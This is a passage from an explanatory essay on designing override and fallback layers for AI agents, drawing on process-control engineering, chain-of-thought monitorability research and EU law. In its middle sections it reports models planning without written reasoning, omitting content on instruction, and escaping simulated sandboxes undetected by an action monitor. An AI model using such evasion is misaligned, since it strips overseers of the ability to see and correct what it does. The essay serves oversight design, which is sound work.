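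The decision logic doesn't assess whether the complex controller's commands are good. It checks only whether the backup could still keep the process safe from its present state, and it switches before that stops being true. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C and its temperature can't rise faster than 0.2°C a second. The logic checks the temperature every 5 seconds, and the backup needs 20 seconds to open the cooling valve and stop the rise. In the worst case, the temperature rises for 25 seconds after a check, so

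switching limit = 100 − 0.2 × (5 + 20) = 95°C

Below 95°C, the complex controller may send any command within the valve's range. Engineers have to verify the fastest possible temperature rise, the backup controller and the comparison with the 95°C threshold, but not the neural network.

Unlike a watchdog timer, Simplex protects the plant from harmful setpoints that arrive on time. It also acts earlier than BCOOLER's automatic return, which triggered only after the plant had broken a limit.

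The difficult part is finding out which states the backup can handle, and one measurement is often not enough. At Institute, the danger came from the concentration of methomyl in a treater that was still fairly cool, so logic that checked only the temperature would not have detected it.

For an agent, the equivalent question is whether someone could undo the next action. The workers can edit the electricity report's files freely because someone can restore an earlier version. Nobody can recall an email to a customer, so the check has to come before the agent sends it. Deleting a database counts as reversible only if someone has tested the backup copy.

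### Are frozen weights enough?

A deployed language model is a fixed controller as long as the supplier doesn't replace the model behind the same name. Its weights don't change in operation, so a company can test a named version, keep using it and go back to it if the next is worse. This is an advantage over BCOOLER, which retrained every day.

But fixed weights only mean that the same context gives the same range of outputs, and the context changes at every step. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 200,000 tokens has 100,000^200,000 possible contexts, which is 1 followed by a million zeros.

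An integral stored in 32 bits can have more than four billion values, but nobody tests them all or needs to, because raising the integral by 10 points always raises the controller's output by 10 points until it reaches a limit. An agent's context is less predictable, since one extra sentence may have no effect or may reverse the agent's next action. That sentence could come from a web page, an email or another agent, so people outside the company can also affect the agent's state.

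The developer's point is strongest at the start of a job, when every run begins from the same instructions and the company's tests apply most directly. By the two-hundredth step, the agent is working from a context that nobody has tested. Starting a fresh context after each override would return the agent to conditions like those the company tested, but any unsaved work would be lost.

### Reading the model's reasoning

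Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A person or another model can read that reasoning, which seems to offer a way to inspect a controller whose weights are unreadable. If the planner writes "the table no longer matches the meter, so I'll order a new one", the manager can step in before the planner acts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses monitorability, a looser standard than inspection. It defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An operator can calculate the next valve position from a PI controller's panel, while someone reading a model's reasoning gets useful evidence about what it may do next, though that evidence can be incomplete or misleading.

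*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

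The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could also plan several steps of a job without any of them appearing in its written reasoning.

Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

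Watching actions alone is not a full replacement. In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

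OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the trend to continue. Models that are better at predicting text after initial training can do more without written reasoning, and later training can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that as models improve, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

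Visible reasoning is therefore useful as an alarm, and a company that can read it should. But it can't serve as the known state in a handoff, because the manager can't be sure that the written plan is complete, and changing a sentence of it doesn't reliably change what the model does next.

### A fixed controller or a fixed override layer

Much of an override's reliability comes from the override layer, which can be simple even if the controller is complex. In openpilot, for example, a small fixed program limits a neural network's steering without interpreting the road.

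| Pattern | What it requires of the controller being overridden |
|---|---|
| Switch that disconnects the controller | Nothing, if the controller has no other route to the equipment |
| Ranked command sources | Nothing, if every command goes through the ranking |
| Interlock | Nothing, if it covers every route to the hazard |
| Shedding to a backup | Nothing, if the backup can cope with the state it inherits |
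| Override that leaves the controller running | It must not treat the person's input as an error to correct, or learn to avoid it |
| Bumpless return to automatic | A small state that someone can read and set |
| Selector between competing controllers | The same, because the unselected controllers have to track the selected output |

The conditions in the first four rows are easy to meet for a motor with one supply cable, but meeting them is most of the work for an agent. That work involves networks, passwords and file permissions, which engineers can inspect, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

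The patterns in the last three rows are harder to make work with a better override layer, because the person and the controller share the job or hand it back and forth. A designer can partly avoid these patterns by using a full stop instead of a shared override, and a fresh start instead of a bumpless return. This is clumsy and would be dangerous in a moving car, but it only delays an electricity report by a few minutes.

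An override layer can also be learned, like Anthropic's classifier or the one in Claude Code's auto mode. Such a layer can catch things that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a polite email that contains a customer's bank details. It can also miss them, and nobody can list in advance which ones it will miss. A sensible design lets the learned layer add blocks but never lift one imposed by the fixed rules. Its mistakes can then cause needless stops, but they can't remove a protection that the company has tested. If stopping is dangerous, as with a reactor's cooling pump, the learned layer's power to block also needs a limit.

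### What EU law requires

Under Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, the control system of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

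The controller may therefore keep learning, but the limits around it have to stay fixed. If the safety function uses self-evolving machine learning, an outside body has to assess it before sale. Lawyers could still dispute whether this requirement covers a network trained before sale and frozen in use, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. The person overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus amendments postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

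Article 14 doesn't prescribe how the stop has to work. A button that ends the agent's program and cancels its passwords is better than one that sends the agent a message asking it to stop, because it doesn't rely on the agent to comply. But it may leave the work in a bad state. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records between databases, there is no safe state to halt in unless someone has designed one, for example by keeping the old database intact until the transfer is complete.
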